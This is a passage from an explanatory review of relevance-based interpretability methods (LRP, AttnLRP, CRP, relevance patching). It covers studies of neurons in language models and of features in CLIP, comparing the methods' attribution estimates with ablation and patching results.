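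Achtibat and colleagues tried this on Phi-1.5, a small language model. Given a sentence about where the ice bear lives, the model completed it with "Arctic". They used relevance to identify neuron 3948 in layer 17. To find out what it detects, they collected the Wikipedia sentences that activated it most and used AttnLRP to mark the important words. The sentences were about cold weather. This is equivalent to ActMax images with heatmaps, because they chose the sentences by activation, not relevance.

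Language models also allow a check that CRP doesn't have. An MLP neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to its token's list, and one can calculate which words this makes more likely. For neuron 3948, these included "freezing", "Arctic" and "skiing". The name "cold" is therefore supported both by what activates the neuron and by its effect on the output.

The researchers then switched off neuron 3948 and strongly amplified a neuron associated with sweets, and the model wrote that ice bears live in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Amplifying a neuron associated with dryness changed the answer to "desert". These edits show that the neurons can push the output toward the concepts they are associated with. They are weaker evidence about how the model arrived at "Arctic", since a strong enough push could override almost any answer. Switching off only neuron 3948 and comparing the fall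 in the "Arctic" logit with the neuron's relevance would test how much the model relied on that neuron.

The documentation for the researchers' software library, LXT (*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*), claims that relevance shows "exactly how important each neuron is". One can check this by comparing relevance with the measured effects of interventions.

### Relevance patching

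Activation patching measures how much an internal activation matters by replacing it. For example, a language model should continue the prompt "When Ben and Anna went to the shop, Ben gave a book to" with "Anna". A second prompt swaps the two names, so the answer is "Ben". One runs the model on the first prompt, replaces one activation with its value from the second, and measures the change in the difference between the two names' logits. This takes a separate run for every component.

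Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, introduced relevance patching, which uses LRP instead:

$$\hat{c} = (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{original}}) \cdot \rho \qquad \rho = \frac{R}{a_{\text{original}}}$$

If an activation is 2 in the original prompt and 5 in the other, and its relevance is 6, then $\rho$ is 3 and the estimated effect is 9. Like attribution patching, RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

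Three small cases show how the estimates can differ. In the first, the list (3, 4) changes to (4, 3) before normalisation, and the estimates are for the effect on the first output. The other two use SiLU, a common replacement for ReLU that multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1. This number depends on the input, but RelP treats it as a constant.

| Swap | Actual change | Gradient estimate | RelP estimate |
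|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, (3, 4) → (4, 3) | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| SiLU, 1 → 0 | −0.73 | −0.93 | −0.73 |
| SiLU, 1 → 3 | 2.13 | 1.86 | 1.46 |

RelP is exact for the normalisation swap because both lists have the same root mean square. It is also exact when SiLU's input falls to zero, but the gradient gives a closer estimate when the input rises to 3. RelP's advantage over the gradient therefore depends on which swaps occur in practice.

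Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about Ben and Anna. The table gives each estimate's correlation with the measured effects, where 1 is a perfect correlation. "Gradient" means attribution patching. The residual stream is the running list of numbers for each token, to which attention and the MLPs add their outputs.

| Model | Residual stream: gradient | Residual stream: RelP | Attention: gradient | Attention: RelP | MLP: gradient | MLP: RelP |
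|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
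| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

RelP was closer to the measured effects in 23 of the 24 comparisons. This is the most direct evidence so far that LRP scores for hidden components can track the effect of changing those components, because the correlations compare each component's estimate with its own measured effect. Filter flipping only showed that groups of highly ranked channels mattered.

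RelP's estimates are much worse for the largest model, Qwen2-7B. Their correlations with the measured effects are between 0.55 and 0.62, so they account for only 30% to 39% of the variation in those effects. Qwen2-0.5B, a smaller model in the same family, scored at least 0.92 throughout with the same LRP rules. Size may be the reason, but one large model isn't enough to tell.

The components in this test are also larger than the channels in a CRP explanation. Jafari and colleagues added up the scores of all the numbers in each component's output, so errors for single neurons could cancel out. The correlation also doesn't test the size of the scores, since it would still be 1 if every estimate were twice the true effect. The test doesn't cover AttnLRP's softmax rule either, because they used no special rule for attention.

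### How few neurons carry a prediction?

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, applied RelP to single MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to match a verb to its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They ranked the neurons, kept the top ones, replaced the rest with their average activations, and measured how much of the logit gap between "have" and "has" survived. If the gap is 4 normally, 0 with every neuron replaced, and 3.8 with only the top neurons kept, those neurons preserve 95% of it.

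About 200 neurons were enough for an almost perfect score. In the reverse test, replacing only those 200 removed almost all of the gap. The neurons were therefore nearly sufficient and necessary, which is a stronger result than the filter-flipping curves gave for channels. RelP also beat Integrated Gradients in almost every setting, using one backward pass instead of ten.

Neurons did about as well as sparse-autoencoder features in this test. Jafari and colleagues had found a large difference in the much smaller Pythia-70M, where about 100 features accounted for most of the behaviour and about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Arora and colleagues suggest that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they used the MLP's outputs. Using the activations just after the nonlinear function, which acts on each neuron separately, they needed about 100 times fewer units than with the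 outputs. This fits the earlier argument that a ReLU makes channels better axes than random directions.

They also studied questions that require working out which state a city is in and then naming the state's capital. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate steps, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

A small set of neurons that explains one prompt may not explain the next. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested five models with up to four billion parameters on six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of neurons with the highest scores, then looked for neurons that made this list in at least half of the examples. With RelP, these shared neurons typically made up only 4.5% of an example's list. Removing them still usually did more damage than removing the same number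 of random neurons. It also hurt performance on their own task more than removing another task's neurons did.

The pattern was the opposite for whole attention heads and MLP blocks. The same components kept appearing (78.4% with RelP), but removing one task's components hurt other tasks almost as much. This suggests caution about generalising from a single CRP explanation. Five channels that explain one photograph of a flicker might not be the ones the network uses for the next flicker, and reference images can't show whether they are.

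Li and Subramani also compared RelP with a method based on Integrated Gradients. The two methods' scores for the same example had a rank correlation of only 0.36, and the sets of components they selected for the same task overlapped by 23%. The sets that the Integrated Gradients method selected for two different tasks overlapped by 56%, so changing the method changed the selected components more than changing the task did.

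*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) seems right to treat RelP as a "hypothesis generator". It uses RelP's scores to select neurons for verb agreement, then changes those neurons and measures the effect. To find out which attention heads carry a neuron's signal, it repeats the change while holding a head's input from that neuron fixed.

### Images and text

Fewer studies have applied relevance to the hidden units of vision transformers. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, use CRP as part of a system for searching and labelling a network's neurons. They crop images that strongly activate each neuron and pass the crops through CLIP, which turns images and text into comparable lists of numbers. The average of a neuron's lists represents that neuron. A user can type "stripes" and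 get the neurons whose averages are most similar to CLIP's list for that word. CRP scores show which of these neurons mattered for a given prediction.

SemanticLens crops away only the parts of an image with less than 1% of the highest relevance, whereas the original CRP masks hid everything below 40%. This lower threshold would have kept both the small bright patch and the large faint area in the earlier example heatmap. But SemanticLens chooses its images by activation, so its labels share the weakness of ActMax. The labelling doesn't involve switching off any neurons, so a neuron flagged as suspicious still needs an ablation test.

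The developers write that CRP is not yet available for vision transformers, and they use enlarged activation maps for those models instead. AttnLRP, which had appeared almost a year earlier, already produced relevances for hidden neurons and heatmaps showing what activates them.

#### Attributing a similarity score

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, studied CLIP. CLIP has no fixed classes, so they explained the similarity between an image and a text such as "cabbage butterfly". They trained a sparse autoencoder with 30,000 features on the last transformer block's output and scored each feature by activation times gradient instead of LRP.

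Unlike a class logit, the similarity score depends only on the directions of the image and text vectors, not their lengths. Suppose the image vector has 3 units of "wings" and 4 units of "leaf", which are perpendicular directions, and the text vector points along "wings". The similarity is then 3/5 = 0.6.

| Feature | Activation times gradient | Actual fall in similarity on removal |
|---|---|---|
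| "Wings" | 0.38 | 0.6 |
| "Leaf" | −0.38 | −0.4 |

The attributions add up to 0 instead of 0.6, for the same reason that the plain rule loses relevance in normalisation layers, so we can't read them as shares of the score. They do show that the leaf lowers the similarity. A popular alternative, the logit lens, compares each feature's direction with the text and would give "leaf" 0, because it doesn't account for how features interact.

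Dreyer and colleagues confirmed their rankings by ablation on 100 ImageNet classes with 50 images each. Activation times gradient beat the logit lens, Integrated Gradients and a random order. Removing the features it ranked highest lowered the similarity the most, and restoring them first recovered it fastest. This was a fairly easy test because only a normalisation and a projection lie between these features and the output.

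They then looked for photographs in which a feature contributed far more than usual for a class, and found over 220 problem cases. Some came from ambiguous words, such as "crane", and others from text in the image. Most of the autoencoder's features were hard to interpret, but those that activated more strongly tended to be clearer.

The paper's best test of a shortcut used a version of CLIP for skin lesions. The researchers trained a classifier on its outputs to recognise melanoma, and found that two of the most relevant features for "non-melanoma" represented a red or pink background. These features contributed 4.9% and 2.8% of the output on average. Making the photographs redder reduced accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised accuracy on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. The classifier clearly used redness, even though the two features' shares were small. Changing the colour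 could also have affected other features.

To address this, they trained a second classifier while adding random amounts of the red feature's direction to the data, so that the direction no longer helped to predict the label. Making the photographs redder lowered this classifier's accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 percentage points, compared with 20.6 for the first. This is stronger evidence linking the problem to that direction than the colour change alone.

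#### Larger models

There seems to be no published test of CRP itself on any of the most capable current models. The applications Fraunhofer HHI lists for CRP are image classification, segmentation and object detection. The interventions on hidden units described here used language models with at most eight billion parameters. Jafari and colleagues chose small and medium-sized open models because they needed full access to the activations and gradients, which LRP also requires.

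Their prompts also had one-word answers, and each prompt had a ready-made counterpart with a different answer. A long reply has no such counterpart, and each of its words has its own logit, so one would have to choose which words to explain. The neurons that matter could also change from one word to the next.
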